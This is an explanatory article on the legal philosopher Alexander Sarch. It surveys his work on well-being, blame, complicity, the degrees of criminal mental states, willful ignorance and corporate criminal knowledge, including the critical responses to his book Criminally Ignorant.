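# Alexander Sarch: legal philosopher of criminal culpability

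## Who is Alexander Sarch, and how did he move from philosophy to criminal law?

Alexander Sarch is a legal philosopher and a professor at the University of Surrey's law school in England. He studies criminal law, especially culpability, or how much the law holds someone at fault for what they have done. The university describes his research as covering mental states, accomplices, corporate crime and the limits of criminal liability, often drawing on moral philosophy.

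Most of this work concerns why courts sometimes convict a person of a crime that requires knowledge of some fact, even though the person did not know it. The courts in effect pretend that the person knew, reasoning that he or she was as much at fault as someone who did. In the introduction to his book *Criminally Ignorant*, available as *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Sarch tries to explain when and why the law may do this. He has since asked related questions about companies, and in a 2019 article with his Surrey colleague Ryan Abbott he considered whether the law could punish an AI system.

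He came to all this from some distance. His doctorate was in philosophy, and crime played no part in it.

### A theory of well-being

Sarch earned his BA at Cornell University and his MA and PhD at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In his dissertation, *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009), he tried to say what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Fred Feldman, who defends a refined form of hedonism (the view that well-being consists in enjoyment), directed the dissertation.

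Sarch rejected theories on which a person's well-being depends entirely on psychological responses, such as pleasures and desires, as well as theories on which it does not depend on them at all, because both clash with widely shared intuitions. He concluded that well-being must have both a psychological and an objective part. He then tested the remaining theories against two imagined lives. The first contains no pleasure or pain but a good deal of success. If that life is worth something to the person living it, then a theory that counts only enjoyment is wrong, even one like Feldman's that adjusts each enjoyment for how far its object deserves it. The second life is very pleasant but contains no success in any worthwhile project. If it too is worth something, then a theory that counts only the satisfaction of worthwhile desires is also wrong. Sarch therefore held that happiness and success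 both contribute to well-being.

Sarch still had to combine them. He found that the simplest formula did not work, and he settled on a more elaborate one, which he named the Discount/Inflation Version of the Happiness and Success Theory of Welfare (DIVHSTW).

The argument depends heavily on the two imagined lives, and a committed hedonist can deny that a joyless success is worth anything to the person who has it. Sarch knew that the method of testing theories against intuitions was being criticised, and he had some sympathy with the critics, but he doubted that ethics would find a better method soon. Around the same time he published a paper against George Bealer's well-known defence of intuition in philosophy. This was consistent with his own use of intuitions, since one can use a method while rejecting a particular argument that it is sound. He also challenged the idea that nothing can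 be good for a person who is incapable of caring about it, which he took to be the main source of resistance to his conclusion. Connie Rosati had given five arguments for a view of this kind. In an appendix, which became an article in 2011, Sarch argued that all five fail.

In his dissertation, Sarch held that how well a person's life goes does not depend entirely on what happens in that person's mind. His later theory of criminal culpability gives a similarly limited role to private attitudes, though this may be no more than a resemblance.

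### From blame to crime

Sarch turned to law gradually. He kept publishing on well-being into the mid-2010s, including a handbook chapter on well-being and the law, while his first papers on blame and punishment were already appearing.

The earliest of these was a joint article with the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, then at New York University; the journal lists Sarch's affiliation as University of Michigan Law. In *Blameworthiness and Time*, Coleman and Sarch (2012) argued against the popular view that to be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of emotions such as resentment and indignation. They objected that the two cannot simply be the same, because such emotions can stop being fitting over time while the person remains blameworthy. If a man cheated a friend thirty years ago, for example, fierce resentment today may well be out of place, yet he is still to blame for what he did.

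A defender of the account could reply that the relevant emotion is the one that was fitting when the deed was fresh. Coleman and Sarch considered the most important ways the account might allow for the passage of time and found none satisfactory. They also concluded that statutes of limitations, which bar prosecution after a set number of years, may have a moral basis. The usual defence is the practical one that witnesses forget and evidence disappears.

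A year later Sarch was writing about criminal law proper. In his book *Attempts*, Gideon Yaffe had defended what he called the Transfer Principle: if the state may legitimately make some conduct a crime, it may also make it a crime to attempt that conduct. Sarch replied in *Two Objections to Yaffe on the Criminalization of Attempts*, whose abstract is on his University of Surrey staff page, *Professor Alexander Sarch*. His first objection is that Yaffe's argument rests on an incomplete assumption about criminalization, and that Yaffe's own repair of the assumption undermines the argument. The second is that people who attempt a crime and people who complete it may differ in how they respond to reasons. An arsonist whom the police catch with the match in his hand might still have stopped at the sight of a child in the window, whereas the one who lit the fire did not stop. If the objections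 succeed, they defeat Yaffe's argument for punishing attempts, but they don't show that attempts should go unpunished. The second objection matters more for Sarch's later work, because how a person responds to reasons became central to his view of culpability.

By January 2015 he was at the University of Southern California. The American Judges Association's post *Mens Rea for Complicity* (2015) lists his affiliation as the USC Center for Law and Philosophy, a joint project of the university's law school and its college of arts and sciences. USC's undated directory page, *Center for Law and Philosophy*, lists Andrei Marmor as director and Yaffe as one of the associate directors.

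Sarch worked with Marmor on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the nature of law. *The Nature of Law* (2001) was substantially revised in August 2015, and Philosophie.ch's bibliography, *Alexander F. Sarch*, credits that version to both of them. The entry covers what makes a rule legally valid and how law gives people reasons to act. Legal positivists hold that validity depends only on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted or what officials accept as law, while natural lawyers hold that a rule's moral content also matters. Atiq, Marmor and Sarch (2025) revised *The Nature of Law* again, with Emad Atiq as a third author. Little of Sarch's criminal law writing depends on the dispute over validity. He mostly takes the existing rules as given and considers whether they are justified.

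The judges' post drew attention to a draft of *Condoning the Crime* (2015), a good example of how he does that. An accomplice is someone who helps or encourages another person's crime, and courts have long disagreed about what mental state an accomplice must have. Take a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a man he knows is planning a burglary. If knowing about the crime is enough, the shopkeeper is an accomplice. If he must intend the burglary to succeed, he is not, since he only wants to be paid for the crowbar. A third approach requires the accomplice to have whatever mental state the burglary itself requires. Sarch finds difficulties in all three and proposes that the accomplice must condone the crime, an idea he develops from the law of agency, which governs when one person answers for another's acts. He adds that complicity comes in degrees and that the law should recognise a lesser form.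 Much of the difficulty then becomes deciding what counts as condoning, since a jury might disagree about whether a shopkeeper who shrugs and takes the money has condoned the burglary.

From 2014 a run of articles on willful ignorance, among them *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017), prepared the ground for the book.

In March 2016, the philosophy blog Leiter Reports wrote in *Rodriguez-Blanco from Birmingham to Surrey* (2016) that the University of Surrey was making several appointments in legal philosophy and wanted one of the largest such groups in Britain. Sarch's Surrey profile does not give the date he arrived. The author note to *Criminally Ignorant*, reproduced by the bookseller Fishpond, calls him a Reader (a British rank the note equates with associate professor) and interim head of the law school. He has since become a professor. The only qualification on his Surrey profile is an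 inactive membership of the New York State Bar. The university's staff list, *People*, also includes Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, and Mikolaj Barczentewicz, with whom Sarch has written about cryptocurrency markets.

Sarch has also written on other subjects outside his main line of work. The University of Surrey lists a 2018 article with D. Wodak on judges whom a mandatory minimum sentence forces to be crueller than they think right. Sarch and Wodak advise these judges to look for an option that is good enough both legally and morally, even if it is not the best by either standard, instead of sacrificing the law to morality or morality to the law. A judge might adopt a permissible but more humane reading of the statute, or impose the sentence while openly condemning the law behind it. A short 2023 book with Ambrose Lee examines offences that forbid conduct not obviously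 wrong in itself, as many regulations do, and looks for ways to reconcile them with the principle that only wrongdoing should be criminal. The cryptocurrency articles apply American market law to bots that copy or jump ahead of other people's trades. In all three cases, Sarch applies a philosopher's methods to questions that a court or legislature could face.

### What a crime requires

Sarch's arguments assume some basic criminal law. According to *The Elements of a Crime*, an open textbook chapter from Saylor Academy, a crime normally has at least three elements: the *actus reus*, which is the prohibited conduct or result; the *mens rea*, which is the guilty mental state the offence requires; and a link between the two. Strict liability offences are a notable exception because they require no guilty mind for at least part of what they forbid.

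Mental states come in a rough order of seriousness, as an example adapted from Sarch shows. At a dinner party, a host serves a salad dressing that contains seafood, and a guest with an allergy falls ill. Only the host's state of mind changes from one version of the story to the next.

The host acts with intention, the highest level, if the host put the seafood in to make the guest ill. American codes often call this purpose. The host acts with knowledge, the next level down, if the host has nothing against the guest and simply likes the taste, but is practically certain that the dressing contains seafood and that the guest will react to it. Sarch defines knowledge in criminal law as being highly certain of something and being right about it. The host is reckless, the third level, if the host suspects that the bottle may contain seafood and serves the dressing anyway, without a good reason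 to run the risk. The host is negligent, the lowest level, if the possibility never crosses the host's mind but a reasonable host would have thought of it and read the label. If the label was wrong and nobody could have known, the host is not at fault.

Recklessness differs from negligence in that only the reckless host sees the risk. The distinction between intention and knowledge is harder to defend, since in both cases the guest is just as ill and the host just as sure of it. In a 2017 article on the doctrine of double effect, summarised on the University of Surrey page, Sarch argued that intending a harm is, other things being equal, more culpable than causing it knowingly, and that American criminal law is committed to some such view.

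The host's mental state can decide whether there is a crime at all. Most offences require a minimum mental state, and a defendant who falls short of it is not guilty of that offence, however bad the outcome. Sarch gives the example of someone who accepts a new laptop from a friend without knowing it is stolen, and who might therefore avoid conviction for receiving stolen property. The mental state also affects the sentence. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, a person who kills purposely or knowingly commits murder. Killing recklessly is ordinarily manslaughter, a less serious felony, and killing negligently is a still less serious offence.

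The guilty mind must be linked to the harmful act. Suppose the host plans to poison the guest, abandons the plan, and a week later serves the seafood by honest mistake. The host had a guilty mind and committed a harmful act, but the two were unrelated. What the link consists of remains unsettled. Sugarman (2026), in *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus*, distinguishes three existing theories, which she calls contemporaneity, actuation and normative theory. Under the first, the guilty mind and the act must overlap in time. Sarch had addressed the problem in 2015 for knowledge and recklessness, which scholars had discussed far less than intention. He rejected a test based on what would have happened if things had been different, and argued that the link depends on normative questions.

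Another host, who is harder to place on the ladder, suspects that the dressing contains seafood but deliberately avoids reading the label because he would rather not find out. He does not know, so by the definitions above he is only reckless. Most of Sarch's work on individual offenders concerns whether a court may still treat someone like him as if he had known.

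## What makes an offender culpable, and when may the law treat ignorance as knowledge?

To test the courts' claim that an ignorant defendant can be as much at fault as one who knew, Sarch starts from the insufficient regard theory, which several criminal law theorists share. On this theory, an act is culpable to the extent that it shows too little regard for interests the law protects. For example, someone who burns down a building for the insurance money, knowing that a person is inside, gives that person's life far too little weight.

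### Bad attitudes that never show

In *Who Cares What You Think?*, Sarch (2017) objected that the theory's defenders had not explained what it means for an act to show insufficient regard. They need to explain this because people have many bad attitudes that no court would punish. Sarch imagines a man named Ted who wants to bomb a mosque. A CIA agent pays him $10,000 not to, and Ted paints his fence instead, hating Muslims as much as before. He is morally contemptible, but he commits no crime by painting his fence. In another version, Ted cannot get explosives, so he sprays anti-Muslim slurs on a public building. That is a fairly minor offence, and his wish to do something far worse does not make it a major one.

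Sarch thinks difficulty of proof can't be the only reason courts ignore such attitudes, since it would still seem wrong to punish Ted for his hatred alone if he freely admitted it.

Sarch rejects the natural proposal that an act shows whatever attitudes caused it. In his counterexample, two thieves, Jack and Jill, each use software to skim $500 in fractions of a cent from other people's bank accounts. Jack thinks of it as a harmless prank. Jill loathes her neighbours and would kill them if she could, but this is the worst she can manage. Far more ill will motivates Jill's theft, yet the two would be guilty of equally serious offences.

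Gideon Yaffe, whose book on attempts Sarch had criticised earlier, was developing a different view, that an act shows what we may infer about the person from the evidence. Yaffe added a "principle of lenity", which says we should assume that the defendant differs as little from a law-abiding citizen as his behaviour allows. Sarch replied that evidence is too changeable to determine what an act shows. Suppose a man who plans to murder his uncle takes a drive to think it over, drives carelessly, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. If he breaks down in court and confesses the plan, everyone can infer that he had a murderer's attitudes, even though he killed by negligence.

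Sarch's own answer, the manifestation account, has two parts. He supposes that each of us has a "repulsion mechanism", the motives that keep us from committing crimes, whether fear of prison or respect for other people. An act can be culpable only if a failure of this mechanism helped cause it. Ted's mechanism did not fail when he painted his fence, because there was no crime for it to prevent.

The other part, lenity, determines how culpable the act is. Under lenity, an act shows only the smallest error in weighing reasons that would lead an otherwise law-abiding person to do it, given the facts as the defendant believed them to be. Sarch borrowed lenity from Yaffe but made it part of what culpability is, so it no longer depends on the evidence.

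Suppose the law gives weight X to the reasons against an act and weight Y to the reasons for it. If the act is an unjustified crime, X is greater than Y, and a perfectly law-abiding person refrains. Someone who goes ahead must give the reasons for the act more weight than the reasons against it. That person may overrate Y, underrate X, or do some of each, but the total error must be slightly more than X − Y. Sarch compares this to moving two sliders on a sound mixing board until one passes the other.

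For Ted's graffiti, Sarch supposes that the reasons against weigh 5 and there are none in favour, so the act's culpability is just over 5. Ted may have given the reasons in favour a weight of 10 and those against 0.1, which would make his actual error 14.9. The difference between the two figures reflects a flaw in his character that the criminal law does not punish.

The same reasoning supports the usual ranking of mental states. It takes a larger error to cause a death one is sure of than to risk causing one, so the knowing killing is more culpable, other things being equal. A callous person who runs a 30 per cent risk of killing someone may still be a worse human being than one who knowingly kills with great regret. Negligence fits less easily, because a driver who is not paying attention may not be weighing any reasons. Sarch suggests that such a driver gives too little weight, perhaps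 unconsciously, to the reasons for watching the road, but admits that this is only a sketch.

Sarch defends the law's lenient measure of culpability by asking what rules people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. They could let the state punish all the ill will a person has, all the ill will that helped cause a crime, or only the ill will that the crime shows, in Sarch's sense. Take an arsonist who burns down an empty building for $5,000 and would have done the same with someone inside. Either of the two harsher systems would punish him for the graver kind of arson. Sarch argues that this would prevent hardly any additional harm and would let the state search people's speech and writings for bad attitudes.

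This argument depends partly on the practical costs of enforcement, although Sarch had rejected a purely practical explanation of the law. He answers that the costs justify a general rule, which holds even when a defendant confesses. A critic could ask why people choosing the rules would not make an exception for confessions.

### Motive and moral blame

On Sarch's account, motives usually don't affect culpability. Suppose Mary steals $5,000 to send her struggling child to a private school, and Barry steals the same amount for a trip to Las Vegas. Apart from their motives, they did the same thing, so they are equally culpable. Or suppose Darryl diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, purely because he hates that person. He is not culpable at all, because saving the five justifies the act on the facts he knows.

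Some offences, such as hate crimes, are exceptions because their definitions include a motive. Sarch handles these by applying the same calculation to a fuller description of the act that includes the motive. He considers it a strength that his theory can accommodate either view of motive, but this also means that the choice of description decides many hard cases. He prefers to leave motives out when a court is deciding guilt, and is open to including them at sentencing.

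Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan defend a rival version of the insufficient regard theory, in which bad motives make an unjustified act more culpable but don't count when the act is justified. Sarch found this combination unstable and wanted an account that treats motives the same way in both cases.

Criminal culpability then resembles moral blame in that both depend on how well a person responded to reasons, but the law recognises fewer reasons than morality does. Douglas Husak, another philosopher of criminal law, holds that the law should presumptively mirror morality and that any departure is regrettable. In his 2021 reply to Husak, Sarch argued that some departures are not regrettable, because people need rules simple enough to follow and would find it easier to talk themselves into offending if the law recognised every subtle moral excuse. A parent who steals to buy medicine for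 a moderately sick child might deserve little moral blame but still be substantially culpable in law.

Husak argues that ignorance can exculpate defendants who did not realise that what they did was wrong. Sarch replies that the law has good reason to presume that citizens are competent moral agents, at least when they do not claim otherwise. He calls such presumptions charitable, though they can work against a defendant who really did not know better.

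### Is it a theory of culpability at all?

The legal philosopher Alec Walen objected that Sarch's theory gives so little weight to the actual quality of a wrongdoer's will that it ranks how wrong acts are, not how culpable people are for doing them.

Sarch answered in 2023 that the will still matters in two ways. Some ill will must help cause the act, and the law never attributes more ill will than the person had. The second point follows from the arithmetic, since anyone who commits an unjustified crime makes an error of more than X − Y. But two thieves with very different wills can still count as equally culpable, so Walen's objection partly applies to ordinary crimes.

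Sarch conceded that his original account gave excuses no special treatment. Lawyers commonly distinguish a justification, which makes an act permissible, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but removes or reduces the person's culpability. Sarch now considers a scientist who steals enriched uranium because a gang has threatened to torture her daughter. A perfect citizen might refuse, given how many people the uranium could harm. But the test in English law is whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have given in, and Sarch adopts that person as the standard for excuses. If such a person would also have stolen the uranium, the scientist's culpability is zero.

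The new standard also allows for partial excuses. Suppose the gang only threatens to smash the windows of the thief's beloved car. A person of reasonable firmness would refuse, but would be somewhat tempted to give in. In Sarch's example, the thief's culpability falls from 40.1 to 35.1.

Sarch thinks the scientist should lose the excuse if she doesn't care about her daughter and steals the uranium out of indifference to the danger, since excuses depend on our sympathy. Motive therefore matters for excuses even if it does not matter for justifications. He has a reason for treating the two differently, but this is no longer the uniform treatment of motive he wanted in 2017.

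### The courier and the suitcase

Suppose a courier agrees to drive a stranger's suitcase across a border. He suspects it contains drugs. The case is unlocked and he has all evening to open it, but he decides he would rather not know. It does contain drugs, and the offence requires him to have known that it did.

Strictly speaking, the courier was only reckless. American federal courts may convict him anyway under the willful ignorance doctrine, because they accept that acting in willful ignorance is as culpable as acting with knowledge (the equal culpability thesis). In a 2014 article, which the University of Surrey page summarises, Sarch reported that federal appeals courts disagree about whether the doctrine requires a particular motive. In the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits, it applies only if the courier stayed ignorant to preserve a defence in case of prosecution. The Ninth Circuit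 and several others require no particular motive.

Sarch thinks neither rule fits the courts' rationale. Suppose the courier leaves the case shut because the stranger's friends are watching and would hurt him if he opened it. He is still reckless to carry it, but he has a decent reason for not looking, and he seems less culpable than someone who knows. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, his reason doesn't matter, so the rule is too broad.

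Now suppose the courier, with nobody watching, leaves the case shut because he will enjoy the drive more that way, and never thinks about a trial. The Eighth Circuit's rule would not treat his ignorance as knowledge. Yet he seems no better than a courier who was preparing his defence, so the rule is too narrow.

Sarch judges willful ignorance by whether the person breached a duty to investigate, rather than by their motive. Webster reproduces the thesis from Sarch's book in *How to Theorise about the Criminal Law*. Suppose two people commit the same offence and differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The ignorant one is at least as culpable if the ignorance involves a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to inform oneself reasonably.

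Sarch defends this by adding up faults committed at different times. Child (2021) sets out the steps in *Knowledge by any other name*. On the evening before the trip, the courier plans to carry the case, sees the risk that it holds drugs, and knows that he could check without undue harm. He breaches his duty by not checking. The next morning he drives off, still aware of the risk, and so acts recklessly. Neither fault alone need be as serious as knowingly carrying drugs, but the two together may be.

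Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the fault of knowingly carrying the drugs be 10.

| Courier | Fault of carrying the case | Fault of not checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the drugs | 10 | – | 10 |
| Could easily have looked | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Could have looked only with some trouble | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Would have been in danger if he looked | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Only the courier who could easily have looked is as culpable as the one who knew. The other two are less culpable, and on Sarch's view a court should not treat them as knowing. They may still be guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness.

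The two faults must also show disregard for the same protected interests, so the courier's failure to check his brakes that evening adds nothing to the drug charge. Child notes that, for a similar reason, Sarch does not let willful ignorance substitute for purpose, which involves a different kind of commitment to the harm.

The argument shows that the faults can add up to the fault of knowing, but it does not quantify them, so juries would have to judge case by case whether a breach was bad enough.

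Yaffe argued for equal culpability in a different way, using a mathematical model based on expected utility. In a 2017 reply summarised by the University of Surrey, Sarch argued that Yaffe's proof fails in certain realistic cases and gives motives more importance than criminal law does. He also suspected that Yaffe was adding up faults too, without saying so.

### More fictions, within limits

In *Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch concluded that the willful ignorance doctrine is only partly justified, because courts apply it to some people who are less culpable than people who act knowingly. But if equal culpability justifies imputation (treating defendants as having a mental state they lacked), courts should also impute knowledge in some cases the doctrine does not cover.

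His main example is repeated reckless ignorance. The courier might carry cases every week and never decide to avoid the truth, but recklessly pass up one chance after another to check. Sarch would let a court treat him as knowing after at least two such failures, if he then acts recklessly and his total fault is great enough. Sarch was thinking especially of lawyers and accountants, who may have good commercial reasons not to notice a client's fraud.

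Sarch would also sometimes count a negligent failure to investigate, followed by a negligent act, as recklessness. He would extend imputation to companies too, but Krebs objected to that extension.

Ferzan (2020) reviewed Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* for the journal *Ethics*. Although Sarch had criticised the theory that Ferzan and Alexander share, Ferzan praised the range and nuance of his arguments, while adding that other theorists might not accept all of them.

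### The critics of 2021

In 2021 the journal *Jurisprudence* published a symposium on the book, with a reply from Sarch. Child broadly accepted that courts should sometimes take earlier fault into account, but doubted that Sarch's version was limited enough. The courier could also stop the car at any moment and open the boot. If each moment of not stopping is a new breach of duty, then almost anyone who is reckless about a fact they could easily check counts as knowing it. Child asks whether an arsonist who is reckless about people being inside a building must count as knowing they are there unless he has searched every room. Sarch requires the breach to be sufficiently culpable, which would exclude some of these cases, but how many depends largely on what counts as sufficient.

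Child sees a related difficulty in repeated reckless ignorance. In the basic case, the courier's plan to carry the suitcase connects his failure to look with the later drive. People who are merely reckless about staying ignorant may have no definite plan, and in their case Sarch refers only to conduct they "contemplated". This weakens the connection that was supposed to justify adding the faults together.

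Child's deeper objection is that being equally at fault is not the same as knowing. Hiding from the decision whether to break the law differs from making that decision, even if both deserve the same sentence. Child would prefer legislators to create new offences, or to name willful ignorance in the statute as an alternative to knowledge. Sarch openly calls the doctrine a legal fiction and argues that, within limits, it serves the interests that criminal law protects. That is a reasonable defence of the punishment but a less convincing defence of the label, since Child's statute could punish the same people without pretending that they knew.

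Mark Dsouza questioned whether Sarch's argument extends to England and Wales. Webster reports that Dsouza thinks willful ignorance is plausibly a rule of evidence there. On that reading, the courier's refusal to look helps to prove that he knew, so no legal fiction is necessary. Sarch's argument is about American federal law, so Dsouza's point limits where it applies but does not refute it. American definitions also leave a smaller gap between recklessness and knowledge, which makes it easier for the faults to add up to the culpability of knowledge.

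Dsouza, Webster, Bebhinn Donnelly-Lazarov and Jan Willem Wieland all doubted that criminal law should generally ignore motive. Webster points out that judges consider motives in sentencing, which is not a minor part of criminal law. Sarch answers with an argument from his 2017 article that, before conviction, a court needs only to decide which offence, if any, the person committed, and can look more closely afterwards. He added there that in an ideal legal system, any good reason a defendant had would already count as a defence or reduce the offence, so ignoring motive could only help defendants. But actual legal systems are not ideal, and Mary, who stole for her child, might well do better if the court considered her motive.

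Webster also questioned Sarch's method. Sarch begins with the central features of existing law and presumes that they are justifiable because they have developed over centuries of practical experience. A philosopher who began with English law might use the same method and reach a quite different theory of willful ignorance. Nor is it obvious that a single notion of culpability must explain everything. Perhaps people are blameworthy for all their ill will, and the law has other reasons for ignoring ill will they do not act on, such as fairness and the difficulty of proof. Sarch resists this by again citing the defendant who confesses, whose hatred is easy to prove but still seems no ground for punishment. This answers the point about proof, but fairness might explain the case just as well.

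Wieland raised the more technical question of whether Sarch's measure of culpability can be compared at all with the rival measure, which counts all the ill will that caused an act. Sarch replied by putting both on one scale and arguing that his is never harsher. He made a similar comparison in 2023, using the example of a thief who steals a car out of hatred for its owner. The theft's culpability is 27 on the rival measure and 9.1 on his.

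## Can a company have a guilty mind of its own?

Sarch measures culpability by how badly an offender weighed the reasons for and against an act. A company is a hard case for any such theory because it has no motives or fears of its own. Its employees do, but each may know only a small part of what the company is doing.

It is also hard to see how to punish a company if punishment means giving wrongdoers the suffering they deserve. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Punish a Corporation* (2017) points out that companies cannot suffer. They can pay fines, but much of the cost falls on shareholders who did nothing wrong. The legal scholar W. Robert Thomas has argued that fines also do a poor job of deterring companies and expressing society's condemnation. In a published response, summarised by the University of Surrey, Sarch found this convincing but asked whether other versions of Thomas's proposed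 reform might work just as well.

### Two doubts about punishing companies

Some societies used to hold inanimate objects liable for harm, which now seems silly. In "Skepticism about Corporate Punishment Revisited", a 2019 handbook chapter, Sarch argued that punishing companies does not repeat this mistake, and addressed two challenges.

The eligibility challenge is that a company is not the right kind of thing to punish. Sarch thinks that asking questions about law helps here, and his later work suggests how. In *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine* (Sarch 2024), published in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, he observed that an organisation's mens rea is always a legal construction, whereas a human being's is supposed to match a real psychological state. On this view, a court has to decide whether there is good reason to treat the company as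 having known something, and does not have to discover a corporate psychology. A sceptic can reply that the law could also construct a guilty mind for a runaway cart. Sarch's safeguard is to require equal culpability, so that a court may impute knowledge to a company only if the company is as much at fault as it would have been had someone in it known.

The reductionist challenge is that a company's culpability is always that of particular people, so the law should punish them and not the company. The 2024 article describes companies that seem seriously at fault even though nobody in them has committed a crime, which suggests an answer to this challenge.

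### What Alice and Betty know

The article's main example uses the letters P and Q, which are replaced here with facts about a filter. An oil company reports to a regulator that one of its plants stayed within its emissions limit, which is false. Alice, on one team, knows that the plant could have met the limit only if its filter ran all year. Betty, on another team, knows that the filter was off in March. They never share this information, so neither realises that the report is wrong.

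Knowingly making a false statement to the government is a crime, but nobody here has done so. American federal law normally holds a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. Most American courts require at least one employee to have had the whole guilty mind, which Sarch calls the Individualist Constraint, so the oil company is not convicted.

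The collective knowledge doctrine would add Alice's knowledge to Betty's. According to the law firm Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), the doctrine's most common form holds that a company knows the sum of what all its employees know, though the doctrine has appeared only sporadically in the case law. Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, attributes the widespread scepticism to a worry that the doctrine treats companies as knowing too much. But he also warns, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, that without a rule of this kind a company can spread information so thinly that nobody ever "knows" it.

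Sarch shares the worry about unlimited aggregation. If the two teams had no reason to talk, and the mistake was nobody's fault, he would not add their knowledge together. He is interested in a version in which the teams usually talk, but the managers stop them. The managers know that people like Alice and Betty tend to look for legal problems, which has cost the company money. So they move the teams to different buildings, give Betty's team another large assignment, and send out confusing instructions for finding the data. They have no particular suspicion about the emissions report, but they hope that nobody will find any legal problems that exist.

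*Criminally Ignorant* opens with a different case, in which the head of a car company suspects his staff are doctoring emissions tests and orders them never to mention it again. He is willfully ignorant, so a court can impute knowledge to him and convict the company through him. The oil company's managers suspect nothing so specific, so ordinary willful ignorance does not cover them. Sarch thinks the company may still be as culpable as if an employee had known the report was false.

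Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein had already proposed a similar limit in 1997. According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, they called the broadest form of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story" and argued that the leading cases had assumed the company was willfully blind. Sarch's limit is looser because he would also allow aggregation where no individual was willfully blind to the particular fact.

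Sarch first defended his version at length in "Corporations Keeping Themselves in the Dark", a chapter of *Criminally Ignorant*. Ferzan found his discussion of companies "particularly illuminating". Beatrice Krebs objected to his defence of the doctrine in the 2021 symposium. In *Wilful ignorance and corporate criminal liability* (2021), she began from the fact that legal systems differ over whether, and how far, a company is liable for its employees' crimes. Sarch treated her objection as one of the five main concerns in his reply, and he has not given up the doctrine. In 2024 he extended the argument from American law to English law, where the rules for companies are quite different.

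### The directing mind

Under the traditional identification doctrine, an English court could convict a company of a crime requiring mens rea only if someone who counted as the company's "directing mind and will" had it. In the leading case, Tesco advertised a special offer, but an assistant put out packs at a higher price and the store manager failed to notice. Tesco escaped conviction because a store manager was not senior enough to count as the company. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* quotes one of the judges, Lord Morris: "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others."

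A later case against Barclays suggested that even a chief executive might not qualify if the full board had to approve the transaction. But the boards of large companies seldom know the details of individual transactions. In the oil company's case, Alice and Betty are too junior to count, and the directors know nothing about the filter.

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the doctrine. According to *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, this was Parliament's first significant change to the common law principles in this area. Section 196 made a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it while acting within their authority. Another section made large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud, unless they had reasonable prevention procedures.

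Sarch welcomed both reforms but argued that neither covers the oil company. The second applies only if someone commits fraud, and nobody has, because fraud requires being at least aware that the statement may be false. Section 196 looks more promising because it also covers a manager who encourages or assists an economic crime. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a manager can be guilty of this without knowing which crime will follow, as long as he believes that some crime will.

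Suppose one of the managers, Sam, has a vague idea that keeping the teams apart will lead to fraud. He is probably guilty of assisting it, and so is the company. Now suppose Sam thinks it through more carefully. He concludes that someone may well make a false statement, but only by mistake, because his scheme will stop anyone from finding out that it is false. Since an innocent mistake is not fraud, he does not believe that he is helping anyone commit fraud. Sarch calls it perverse that Sam avoids liability by thinking harder about how to avoid it.

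Other provisions of the 2007 Act might be used to convict Sam. One covers people who are reckless about whether the person they assist will have the guilty mind, but Sam is confident that nobody will. Another is so confusingly drafted that Sarch does not rule out a court using it against Sam, though he thinks this unlikely. Sarch notes that Sam could also try to persuade a jury that he had acted reasonably.

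### Why not simply punish Sam?

Parliament could make it a crime for Sam to help bring about the actus reus of fraud while keeping others from forming the mens rea. Sarch opposes this because the 2007 Act is already very broad. The new offence could apply to a manager who separates two teams because their members keep quarrelling, and knows that in a large company some false statement will probably result.

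Parliament could limit the offence to managers who interfere in order to avoid liability. Sarch objects that a court would then have to investigate a manager's private reasons, which might include a wish to save face or to annoy a colleague. Managers would find it hard to tell in advance what was criminal.

The narrower offence would also miss some cases. Several managers might each put up a small barrier, believing that the others' barriers will be enough and that his own makes no difference, so none of them believes he is assisting anything. Or the managers might separate the teams for some other weak reason, while happily accepting that this could keep legal problems hidden. They don't intend to avoid liability, but they are reckless about it. Sarch sees these as faults in how the company is organised, and he wants the law to respond by convicting it.

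This is his best reply to the reductionist, but a reductionist can grant that no manager has committed a crime and still insist that all the *moral* fault belongs to the managers, in small shares. The example shows that criminal liability does not always reduce to the liability of individuals, but it's less clear that the same is true of culpability.

### A narrow form of aggregation

Sarch proposes letting courts impute knowledge of a fact to a company if three conditions hold. First, one or more senior managers, acting within their jobs and for the company's benefit, interfered with the proper flow of information or with how the company makes decisions. Second, they intended to help the company avoid criminal liability or were aware that they were doing so. Third, they knew or should have known that without the interference someone in the company would very probably have learned the fact.

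In Sam's case, the court could put Alice's and Betty's knowledge together, draw the conclusion that they would probably have drawn themselves, and convict the company of fraud. It would not convict Sam, Alice or Betty. Sarch told the university's press office that prosecutors should ask courts to use the doctrine in "extreme cases of evasion" (Gould, 2024, *Courts may permit companies to be convicted of crimes*).

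The second condition still requires a court to find out what the managers were thinking, which is close to the inquiry that Sarch disliked when an individual's guilt depended on it. The stakes are lower here, since nobody goes to prison, but the company also needs to know in advance what is forbidden. The condition also covers mere awareness, so a manager who separates two quarrelling teams for a good reason, but realises that this may shield the company, could satisfy it. To exclude that manager, a court would have to rely on the word "proper" or on the underlying requirement of equal culpability. Sarch says the details are open to refinement.

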